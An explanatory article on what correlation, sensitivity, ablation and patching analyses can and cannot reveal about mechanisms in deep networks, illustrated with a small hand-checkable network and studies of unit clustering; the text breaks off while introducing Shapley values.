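# What correlation and sensitivity analyses can and cannot show about mechanisms in deep networks

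## What do correlation and sensitivity analyses measure?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what each part is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Many start with statistics on single units. Correlation analyses compare the activity of units across many inputs. Sensitivity analyses use derivatives to measure how much one quantity in the network changes when another changes slightly. Both often serve as evidence about mechanisms, meaning which parts of a network work together to produce a behaviour. How strong that evidence is depends on what the analyses measure, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

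### A small network

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, followed by one layer of four units, A, B, C and D, and two outputs, y and z. A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer, and its activation is its value on a given input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses "neuron" in the same broad way, for any single dimension of a layer's activation vector.

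Each unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds the products and a constant. Its activation is this sum if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The outgoing weights determine how much each activation adds to the two outputs.

| Unit | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Constant | Weight to y | Weight to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
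| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A is active when x₁ is 1, B when x₂ is 1, and C only when both inputs are 1. The output y equals A + B − 2C, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise (an "exclusive or"). The output z copies x₁ through D.

A mechanism is the set of network parts, and the causal interactions between them, that produces a behaviour. A, B and C form the mechanism for exclusive or, and D belongs to a different one. Mueller and colleagues point out that in the literature on causality, "mechanism" means a causal chain from a cause to an effect, while in mechanistic interpretability it often refers more loosely to any reverse engineering of how a network behaves. They favour the causal sense, which has the advantage that a claim about a shared mechanism can turn out false.

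### Correlation

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the activations of two units follow a straight line over a set of inputs:

r = Σ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₖ − ā)² × Σ (bₖ − b̄)² )

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two activations on the kth input, ā and b̄ are their averages, and the sums run over the whole dataset. The result lies between −1 and 1. Dividing the numerator by the number of inputs minus one gives the covariance, which grows with the scale of the activations. The correlation's denominator removes that dependence. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compute both measures because a few highly variable units can dominate the covariance results for a whole layer. They also drop the sign, so a strong negative correlation counts as strong similarity.

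If the four possible inputs occur equally often, the correlation is 1 between A and D, 0.58 between A and C, and 0 between A and B. Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ usually agree. Of 100 inputs, 45 have both at 0, 45 have both at 1, and each of the two mixed cases occurs five times. The correlation between A and B rises from 0 to 0.8, although the network's weights have not changed. Pearson's coefficient therefore depends on the dataset as well as on the two units.

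### Sensitivity

Sensitivity comes in two forms. Input sensitivity is the derivative of a unit's activation with respect to the inputs. When both inputs are 1, A has a derivative of 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, while C has a derivative of 1 with respect to each. Output sensitivity is the derivative of an output with respect to the unit. The output y has a derivative of 1 with respect to A and B, −2 with respect to C, and 0 with respect to D.

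In this network, the output sensitivities are the outgoing weights, since nothing lies between the units and the outputs. In a deeper network, they also depend on the later layers, so the same unit can have a large derivative on one input and a zero derivative on another. Input sensitivity varies even in this network. For example, when both inputs are 0, the sum inside C is −1, so a slight change to either input leaves C at 0. A derivative describes the effect of small changes around one input, and larger changes can have quite different effects.

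Lange and colleagues compare two units by multiplying their lists of derivatives entry by entry, adding up the products and averaging over the dataset. They class covariance and input sensitivity as "upstream" measures, which show whether the inputs affect two units in similar ways. Output sensitivity is a "downstream" measure, which shows whether changes to two units affect the output in similar ways. Their other downstream measure, the second derivative of the loss (the error score that training lowers) with respect to both units, measures how much the effect of one unit depends on the other. In their experiments, the upstream and downstream measures rarely sorted units into the same groups.

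### Ablation and activation patching

Correlations come from observing a network as it runs, whereas interventions change something inside it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that observation shows what a model represents, while intervention shows what it uses.

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input, to see how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

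Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from a run on a second input, chosen so that the experiment tests only the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter copies activations from a language model's run on "The Louvre is in" into its run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, this suggests that the copied activations deal with the landmark.

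Both techniques measure a unit's indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define as the output on a normal run minus the output on a run in which the researcher has set the unit to some other value. With both inputs at 1, setting C to zero changes y from 0 to 2, so the indirect effect is −2. With only x₁ at 1, the same ablation changes nothing because C is already zero. An output sensitivity estimates such an effect without intervening on the unit, so Mueller and colleagues do not count gradient methods as strictly causal.

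### Four claims about a pair of units

"These two units are correlated" easily turns into "these two units work together". Between the two statements lie several claims, each of which can hold while another fails:

- The two units vary together over some dataset.
- The same features of the input drive both.
- Both have the same effect on the output.
- Both take part in one computation.

The small network contains a pair for each way of pulling these apart.

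| Pair | r, inputs independent | r, inputs usually agree | Same input drives both? | Same effect on the outputs? | One computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0 | 0.80 | No | No | No |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| A and B | 0 | 0.80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 0.58 | 0.90 | In part | No, opposite | Yes |

B and D share no inputs or outputs. They correlate at 0.8 in the second dataset only because x₁ and x₂ tend to occur together there. A and D have identical incoming weights, so they correlate perfectly on any dataset in which x₁ varies. A researcher with only recordings could not tell them apart, even though A affects only y and D affects only z.

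A and B show the reverse. When the inputs are independent, the two units are uncorrelated, but a small increase in either one raises y by the same amount. The network needs both units to compute exclusive or.

A and C push y in opposite directions, so they don't have the "same effect", but neither produces the correct y without the other. (The output-sensitivity measure of Lange and colleagues ignores the sign, so once normalised it would rate them as perfectly similar.) A researcher can detect this dependence by removing the units separately and then together. When both inputs are 1, the correct value of y is 0. Without A, y is −1 and the squared error is 1. Without C, y is 2 and the squared error is 4. If the two units mattered independently, removing both would give an error of 5. Instead, y becomes 1 and the error is 1, because each removal partly offsets the other. For A and D, the same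 test gives an error of 1 for each removal and 2 for both, as expected of separate mechanisms.

Here, two units count as functionally related only if they have similar effects on the output or take part in the same computation. Not everyone uses the term this way. Lange and colleagues treat upstream and downstream similarity as rival answers to what "functionally similar" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) allows a description of a component's role to give either the causes of its activation or the consequences, but prefers both. The stricter usage suits questions about mechanisms because a mechanism produces a behaviour, and a unit that makes no difference to the behaviour is not part of the mechanism, however closely its activation tracks the relevant feature. In the small network, D tracks x₁ as closely as A does, but y would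 be the same without D.

### Why researchers rely on these statistics

Researchers use these analyses mainly because they take less computation than exact interventions. A single run of the network gives the activation of every unit on that input, and correlations can be computed from stored activations alone. One backward pass then gives the derivative of an output with respect to every unit. Mueller and colleagues note that exact interventions need a separate run for each unit. The number of runs grows rapidly when the question concerns sets of units, since a layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs. Sharkey and colleagues warn that even one intervention per component can take too much computation to be practical in large models or on long texts, and they list several gradient-based approximations that researchers use instead.

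These statistics also cover every unit without requiring a hypothesis in advance, which is useful again for studying single neurons. Many researchers had stopped using single neurons as a unit of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They favoured sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the multilayer perceptron layers of language models are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs provide.

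Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, lists correlations between features and neurons. One example is a feature that an SAE found in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The feature's automatic label is "terms related to the act of cleaning". A table headed "Correlated Neurons" lists neurons 723, 162 and 113, each of which has a Pearson correlation of 0.11 with the feature, so a straight-line relation accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance. The table also gives each neuron's cosine similarity to the feature, which is only 0.02. Cosine similarity is the same calculation as Pearson correlation, but without subtracting the averages.

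The page also lists words whose scores the feature raises, including "cleaner" and "linen", which is some evidence of how the feature affects the output. The table gives no such evidence for the three neurons. They may help to produce words about cleaning, or they may only tend to be active in the same sentences as the feature. The table is a standard part of these pages. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide lists correlated neurons among the details on a feature's page, and Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), open-source software that generates such pages, includes correlations for each feature. Neuronpedia has some 50 million searchable features and other directions, so a statistic that a computer can fill in automatically is appealing.

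Before these tools existed, neuroscientists already worried that researchers were mistaking recorded activity for function. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, distinguish "functional connectivity", which means only that the activity of two neural systems is statistically dependent, from "effective connectivity", the influence of one system on another. They trace the idea of effective connectivity to Gerstein and Perkel's 1969 work on recorded nerve impulses. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that words such as "connectivity" and "flow" nevertheless led neuroscientists to present correlations as mechanisms, and they include one of Kording's earlier papers among their examples.

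In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's 3,510-transistor processor, whose workings engineers know completely. While the chip started up video games, they recorded each transistor's switching as if it were a neuron's firing. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five shown in the paper had no direct connection with pixel brightness, and they suspected that the tuning reflected differences between stages of a game. Correlations between pairs of transistors were mostly very weak and revealed little about what any of them did.

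Artificial networks have no engineer's diagram like the one that exposed the error in the chip example. But as Lindsay (2022) observes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, an experimenter can record every unit of an artificial network at once and alter any of them at will, which is not possible in a brain. An explanation based on recordings can therefore be tested directly.

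## Why can two units be correlated without sharing a mechanism?

Units B and D in the small network take different inputs and feed different outputs, yet they correlate at 0.8 when the two inputs usually agree. Changing either unit has no effect on the other. Large networks can have many more correlations of this kind, because all the units in a layer respond to the same image or passage of text.

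### Where correlations come from

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, argued in a 1956 book that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they share an earlier cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for his example of two actors who eat at the same restaurants. On 10 per cent of nights the food is tainted, and each actor then falls ill with a probability of 0.8. On other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. Among the tainted nights alone, the correlation disappears, since both fall ill on 64 per cent of them, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause "screens off" one illness from the other.

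Biswas and Shlizerman (2020), in *Neuro-PC*, list the same possibilities for nerve cells: cell A may drive cell B, B may drive A, or a third cell may drive both. Pearson's coefficient is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish between them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that in language models, too, a correlation fits a direct cause and a confounder (an outside factor that drives both variables) equally well, and that telling them apart requires an intervention. A higher coefficient doesn't help because, as Mehler and Kording point out, one unobserved neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two others.

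Selection is another source of correlation. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose the two parts fail independently. A mechanic sees only cars that failed to start, and among these cars, a charged battery means a broken starter. The two faults are therefore correlated among the cars the mechanic sees, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

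Filtering the test inputs can also create a correlation. In the small network, A and B are uncorrelated if the four possible inputs are equally common. If a researcher keeps only the inputs for which y is 1, exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 each time, so the correlation between A and B becomes −1. Keeping only the inputs for which y is 0 makes it +1.

### The input as a common cause

Units in a standard feedforward layer have no connections to one another, so one cannot drive another. Each unit computes its activation from the previous layer's activations, and so on back to the input. Any two activations in a layer are therefore functions of the same input, both before and after training.

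Now suppose that a researcher runs the network a thousand times on one image. Apart from tiny rounding differences, each unit takes the same value every time, so there is no variance, and without variance there can be no covariance. A standard identity in probability theory makes the consequence precise. It splits the covariance of two units into two parts:

Cov(A, B) = [average covariance of A and B with the input held fixed] + [covariance, across inputs, of their average responses]

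In a deterministic network, the input fixes every unit's activation, so all correlation within a layer comes from differences between inputs, as transformed by the weights. A shared input does not guarantee a correlation, since two units may respond to independent aspects of it. Units in different layers can affect one another, but they also have the input as a common cause, so their correlation reflects both influences.

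A language model's activations are also fixed for a given text. Its answers vary because each next word is drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and that word then becomes part of the input.

Brains are different, because a neuron's response varies even when the stimulus does not. Neuroscientists therefore work with both parts of the covariance. As *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* describes, "signal correlations" compare two neurons' average responses across stimuli, while "noise correlations" compare their fluctuations when the experimenter repeats one stimulus. Noise correlations exclude the effects of shared stimulation, so they can carry some information about wiring. But according to *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings*, they can also reflect a different common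 cause, changes in activity that affect a whole population of neurons.

*Learning-associated flexibility of cortical taste coding is impaired in Shank3 knockout mice* illustrates why it matters to separate signal correlations from noise correlations. Neurons were active together more in mice lacking the gene *Shank3* than in normal mice. Signal correlations did not differ, but noise correlations were higher in the mice without the gene, so the extra joint activity did not come from neurons responding more similarly to tastes. An ordinary deep network has only signal correlations, so this comparison can't be made in one.

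Computing correlations over pictures of a single class, such as dogs, can imitate noise correlations only in part, because the pictures still differ in pose, lighting and background. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* distinguishes this "external" noise, which comes from irrelevant features of the stimulus, from the "internal" noise that remains when the whole stimulus is the same. A deterministic network has no internal noise, so its correlations within a class are entirely external. For example, two units may correlate across dog pictures only because both respond to grass.

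The exceptions are networks with added randomness. Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen units to zero on each run. If two units in the next layer both take input from a unit that drops out, they change together even though the network's input stays the same. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, so it does not affect the correlations researchers measure in the finished network.

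Some neuroscientists have added noise to make networks more like brains. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) matched the noise in a network's activations to the level in neural recordings to make the comparison fair. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018) added noise whose correlation between units depended on how far apart the units were and what they responded to. In 10 of 12 cases, a model with correlated noise performed best on partly hidden images. Correlated noise can therefore help a network, but here the correlations come from a rule the researchers chose, so finding them would reveal nothing new about the mechanism.

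### From weights to correlations

For linear units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, we can derive how much of a correlation comes from the inputs. Let w_A and w_B be the lists of incoming weights of units A and B. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between inputs i and j.

A's departure from its average is the weighted sum of the inputs' departures from theirs. (Any constant in the unit cancels out.) Multiplying this sum by the corresponding sum for B, and averaging over the dataset, gives one term for each pair of inputs: A's weight on input i, times B's weight on input j, times the covariance of the two inputs. In matrix notation, the total is w_A′Σw_B. The variance of A is the same expression with w_A in both places. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

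corr(A, B) = w_A′Σw_B / √(w_A′Σw_A × w_B′Σw_B)

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the formula reduces to the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights. Otherwise the units can correlate even if that similarity is zero. The formula does not include the outgoing weights, so the correlation does not depend on what the network does with A and B afterwards.

In this example, two units each copy one input, so A = x₁ and B = x₂. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula's numerator is therefore 0.9 and its denominator is 1, so A and B also have a correlation of 0.9. That correlation is the same for each of the following outputs y, although B's effect on y is different in each.

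| Output | Effect on y of raising B by 1 | corr(B, y) if corr(x₁, x₂) = 0.9 | corr(B, y) if corr(x₁, x₂) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = A + B | +1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| y = A − B | −1 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| y = A | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

When y = A − B, both the correlation between the units and their correlations with the output can be misleading. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. They tend to rise and fall together but have opposite effects on y, so most of their variation cancels out and y has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The covariance of A with y is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so their correlation is 0.1/√0.2, or about 0.22. For B it is −0.22. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the correlation between A and B falls to 0, while the size of each unit's correlation with y rises to about 0.71.

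The network is the same in both datasets. Raising A by 1 always raises y by 1, and replacing A with its average causes a mean squared change in y of 1 in both datasets. When y = A, B has no effect on y but correlates with it at 0.9. Ranking B's importance by its correlation with y would therefore place this case far above the one in which y depends on B.

Real units are usually nonlinear, which changes the correlations but not the argument. The most common nonlinearity is the ReLU, the rule used in the small network, which replaces negative sums with 0. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed and both A and B apply the ReLU, the correlation between A and B drops only from 0.90 to 0.87. In deeper layers, Σ is the covariance matrix of the previous layer's activations, so correlations carry over from one layer to the next and change along the way. These changes need not affect the output. *Contravariance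 Theory* (2026) shows that networks that compute the same function can differ arbitrarily in how similar their internal responses to different stimuli are.

### Related units that do not correlate

The reverse error is to conclude from a low correlation that two units are unrelated. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that two variables can be uncorrelated even if a causal mechanism connects them. For example, a unit with value x may cause a later unit to take the value |x|, the size of x without its sign. If each value of x is as likely as its negative, the correlation between the two units is 0, although x determines |x|. Pearson's coefficient measures only how well a straight line fits, and here the best line is flat.

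A network can compute |x| with two ReLU units. P equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and Q equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Their sum is |x|, and both are necessary, since without Q the output would be 0 for every negative x. P and Q are never active on the same input, so the mean of their product is 0. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, each unit has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Their covariance is therefore 0 − 0.40 × 0.40, or about −0.16, and dividing by 0.34 gives a correlation of about −0.47.

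A method that groups units by positive correlation would put P and Q in different groups. Ignoring the sign of the correlation, as Lange and colleagues do, would give them a higher similarity score. But if two units in an image classifier detect objects that never appear in the same picture, ignoring the sign would raise their score too, whether or not they share any computation.

Multiplication is even harder to detect. Suppose that units U and V are independent, that each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the output is their product, UV. Then U and V have zero correlation with each other and with the output. U alone does not help predict the output, but U and V together determine it. A more general measure of dependence would detect the link between x and |x|, but no measure can detect one between U and V, because they are independent. They are related only in that the network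 multiplies them. Ablation reveals this relationship, because setting either unit to zero makes the output zero on every input. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that variables can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group, and that this could be considered a limitation of their method, which scores units two at a time.

### Can partial correlation remove the common cause?

The usual statistical remedy for a common cause is partial correlation. *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity* explains the procedure with three variables. The researcher predicts A from the third variable, C, by linear regression, does the same for B, and then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The result can also be calculated directly from the ordinary correlations:

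r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

This works well under the right conditions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example are two pixels that correlate at 0.9 only because both depend on the brightness of the scene. Each unit then correlates with brightness at √0.9, or about 0.95. The product of these two correlations is 0.9, so the numerator is 0 and the correlation disappears.

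Partial correlation can correct a wrong sign. Let s and u be independent inputs, each with a variance of 1. An early unit A equals s + u, and a later unit E equals A − 3s. Raising A raises E, yet their correlation is −0.32 because s pushes them in opposite directions. Holding s constant gives a correlation of +1. Mehler and Kording describe the same reversal, a form of Simpson's paradox, for two neurons whose activity depends on the brain's level of attention.

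*Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* argues that brain imaging studies should replace ordinary correlations with partial ones because this removes many false connections. The paper concedes that partial correlations are not perfect measures of causality. In deep networks, they can fail in several ways.

Adjusting for a common cause fully removes the correlation it produces only if the researcher has measured that cause accurately. In the pixel example, if half the variance in the record of scene brightness is error, adjusting for it reduces the correlation between A and B only from 0.90 to 0.82. The pixels of a photograph also depend on the subject, the camera and the photographer's habits, most of which no dataset records. Mehler and Kording similarly argue that in the brain, for every confounder a researcher can control, there are countless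 others that nobody can observe.

Ordinary partial correlation removes only the linear effects of a shared cause. Suppose two units each equal |s| plus a separate signal with the same variance as |s|. They correlate at 0.5 only because of s. But s does not correlate with |s|, so adjusting for s leaves the correlation at 0.5. Adjusting for |s| would remove it, but the researcher would have to know to use that function.

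Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, tested a related linear correction on whole networks. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives two networks a high score if the pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. They made two scrambled copies of an image classifier by adding random noise to its parameters. In the first layer, the two copies scored 0.99, while the original network and a version trained further on a similar type of image scored 0.95. Similar images tend to produce similar activations in early layers even if the weights are random. After they subtracted the part of the similarity between activations that they could predict from the similarity between the images, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

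They then compared 50 newly trained networks with the original one, using pairs of scrambled networks as the baseline. By the corrected score, all 50 were more similar to the original than chance in the first four of the network's eight blocks of layers, but at most 4 per cent were in the last four. The correction may miss nonlinear effects in later layers, although adding polynomial terms to the regression barely improved its fit. The networks had also trained on different sets of images, so their later layers may really have been less alike.

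**Common effects.** Adjusting for a variable that two units both influence can make the units correlated. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that omitting a common cause can bias a result, and so can adjusting for a common effect. If A and B are independent and y = A − B, adjusting for y takes their correlation from 0 to +1, because B must rise with A to keep y constant. If a third independent unit also adds to y and all three have the same variance, the partial correlation between A and B is 0.5. The correlation is positive in both cases, even though A and B have opposite effects on y.

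Two units can easily be correlated without sharing a mechanism if a researcher pools several layers and adjusts the correlation between each pair of units for all the others, as partial correlation analyses of brain regions do. *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation in Functional MRI Effective Connectivity* shows that the partial correlation between two regions is structurally zero only if neither affects the other and they do not jointly influence a third. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, so almost any pair in the same layer could have a nonzero partial correlation just because both feed the same units.

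The researcher knows from the order of the layers which units can be causes and which can be effects, so they can adjust only for earlier layers. Unlike a neuroscientist, they can also record every unit in those layers. But all of a deterministic unit's variation comes from its inputs. In the pixel example, A equals x₁, so adjusting for x₁ leaves no prediction errors to correlate, and the formula gives 0/0. The same happens to any linear unit after adjustment for the whole previous layer. A partial correlation is defined only if the researcher leaves out some of the causes, and its value depends on which ones.

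Exact copies cause a similar problem for algorithms that reconstruct causal graphs from tests of conditional independence. These algorithms commonly assume that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Faithfulness Condition. Units A and D in the small network violate this assumption because they always have the same value. Only D produces the output z, but once either unit's value is known, the other adds no information about z. An algorithm that removes a link whenever it finds such an independence could therefore remove both units' links to z, including the link from D that the network uses to compute z.

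## Do a unit's responses show what it does to the output?

Correlations between units' activations do not show what the network does with those activations afterwards. Researchers have measured both the responses and the effects of units in trained networks to find out how often units with similar responses have similar effects. Some grouped the units by response and again by effect, then compared the groupings. Others removed units and checked whether the units' responses had predicted the damage.

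### Grouping units by response and by effect

Lange and colleagues used two upstream and two downstream measures of similarity. For two units with activations a and b, the measures are:

- Activation covariance (upstream): | Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) | / (K − 1)
- Input sensitivity (upstream): | Σₖ Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)(∂b/∂xᵢ) | / K
- Output sensitivity (downstream): | Σₖ Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂a)(∂yⱼ/∂b) | / K
- Loss Hessian (downstream): | Σₖ ∂²L/∂a∂b | / K

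The sum over k runs through the K inputs in the dataset. Each xᵢ is one input value, such as a pixel; each yⱼ is one output; and L is the loss. The vertical bars mean absolute value. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, usually with respect to a network's weights but here with respect to its activations.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which makes eight in all. It divides the similarity of A and B by √(A's similarity to itself × B's similarity to itself), so the result lies between 0 and 1. For covariance, this gives the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient.

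To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues borrowed a method from network science. It searches for the clustering with the highest modularity score, Q:

Q = [share of the total similarity that lies within clusters] − [share expected by chance]

If a cluster's units account for a fraction f of the layer's total similarity, the expected share of that total within the cluster is f².

In the small network from earlier, the clusters depend on the similarity measure. When the two inputs are independent, the correlation is 1 between A and D, 0.58 between C and each of the other units, and 0 for the remaining pairs. The best clustering puts A with D and B with C. These clusters contain 0.577 of the total similarity, against an expected 0.512, so Q is 0.065. With normalised output sensitivity, A, B and C have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to D, so the method groups A, B and C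 and leaves D on its own. Only this clustering matches the network's two mechanisms.

Lange and colleagues ran the same comparison on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Each network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers of 64 units, and ten outputs. They trained 270 networks, nine for each of 30 settings, which varied the amount of dropout and the strength of two penalties on large weights. They discarded the 21 networks that scored below 80 per cent on test images, which left 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks as a null model, a comparison case without the structure in question.

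The researchers expected all the measures to produce similar clusters. On average, the upstream measures agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Each comparison used a single layer of a single network, so the disagreement came entirely from the choice of measure.

The split between upstream and downstream clusters already existed in the untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Learning therefore did not create the mismatch between responses and effects.

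Within the families, however, much of the agreement between downstream measures existed before training, whereas the upstream measures came to agree only through training. The formulas suggest why. In a ReLU network, the outputs respond linearly to small changes in a hidden unit, so the second derivative of the loss uses the same output derivatives as output sensitivity, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With the usual classification loss, if an untrained network gives all ten digits about the same probability, this weighting only subtracts each unit's average effect on the outputs and rescales the result. The two downstream measures should therefore give similar clusters from the start. The upstream measures have less in common. In the first layer, input sensitivity compares the units' incoming weights, while covariance also depends on how the pixels vary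 together.

In the last hidden layer, the output derivatives are the outgoing weights. Output sensitivity there compares two units' outgoing weights and doesn't depend on the test images. Activation similarity doesn't use those weights, so the two measures need not agree, and any agreement would have to come from training.

The averages include networks with weak penalties or little dropout, in which even the upstream measures agreed little with one another. If a layer has no clear groups by a given measure, the best clustering is partly arbitrary, so a mismatch with the downstream clusters is less informative. A mismatch is stronger evidence in the more strongly regularised networks, where the upstream measures agreed closely. Very strong use of one of the weight penalties did produce moderate agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but only for the unnormalised downstream measures.

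Dropout raised modularity more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues suggest that the copies serve as backups, supplying similar information to the next layer when a unit drops out. A high correlation between two such units can therefore reflect real redundancy, but the high modularity score reflects this duplication and has little to do with dividing a task into parts.

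The networks were small and fully connected, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. None of their measures involves removing units. The two downstream measures are derivatives, which can miss a unit whose effect appears only with a larger change.

### Removing groups of correlated units

If correlated units really work together, removing a cluster of them should do more damage, or more specific damage, than removing the same number of units at random. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran this test on several image classifiers. They represented each network as a graph whose nodes were units. In one version, the strength of each link was the size of the weight between two units. In the other, it was the square of the correlation between them, calculated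 from the ranks of their activations. (In convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across the whole image, they treated each filter's full map of activations as one unit.)

An algorithm then divided the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks. Because a cluster could extend over several layers, they tested its units one layer at a time. They compared each of these groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and measured three things:

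- Importance is the fall in accuracy when they removed the group.
- Class-specificity is the gap between the most and least damaged class.
- Shared response is how strongly a single artificial image could excite the whole group.

They summarised the results with a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many groups rank near the top of their random comparisons, and would be 0.98 by chance. The effect measure is the average over all groups of 2x/(x + m), where x is a group's value and m is the average for its random comparisons. A result of 1 means no difference. The results for clusters built from correlations across the whole network were as follows.

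| Network and dataset | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect measure | Class-specificity, effect measure | Shared response, effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not tested |

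In every network, more of the correlated groups were highly important than chance would predict, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one. The largest average difference in the table was in VGG-16, where removing a correlated group did roughly a quarter more damage than removing a random one. In three of the networks, removing a correlated group did less damage on average. Correlation-based clusters are a reasonable place to look for important groups, but membership in a cluster is weak evidence about any particular unit's importance.

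Redundancy could produce both results. Removing a whole set of near-copies may delete a piece of information completely, whereas removing a random group of the same size usually leaves some copies in place but affects more kinds of information.

The correlated groups scored lower on class-specificity than random groups in all five networks. Units in a correlated group did tend to respond to the same image, most clearly in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. However, shared response is an upstream measure, and one would expect correlated units to do well on it. Hod and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the groups perform coherent subtasks, though not ones tied to single classes. The removals support the claim that some groups matter but, as Hod and colleagues acknowledge, do not identify the subtasks.

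Clusters built from weights alone, without running the network on any data, gave similar results overall to clusters built from correlations between activations. This surprised Hod and colleagues, who thought leaving out the activations might make the clusters worse.

### Dividing the output among the units

Removing one unit at a time can give misleading answers when units interact. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1. If the output is their product, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each appears to account for all of it. If the output is the larger of the two activations, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

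The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, is a way of dividing a result among those who produced it. To calculate it for a network, imagine adding the units one by one in some order and noting how much each changes the output when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of units, S is the set of units before unit i in a given order, v is the output that a set of units produces, and the sum runs over all N! orders.

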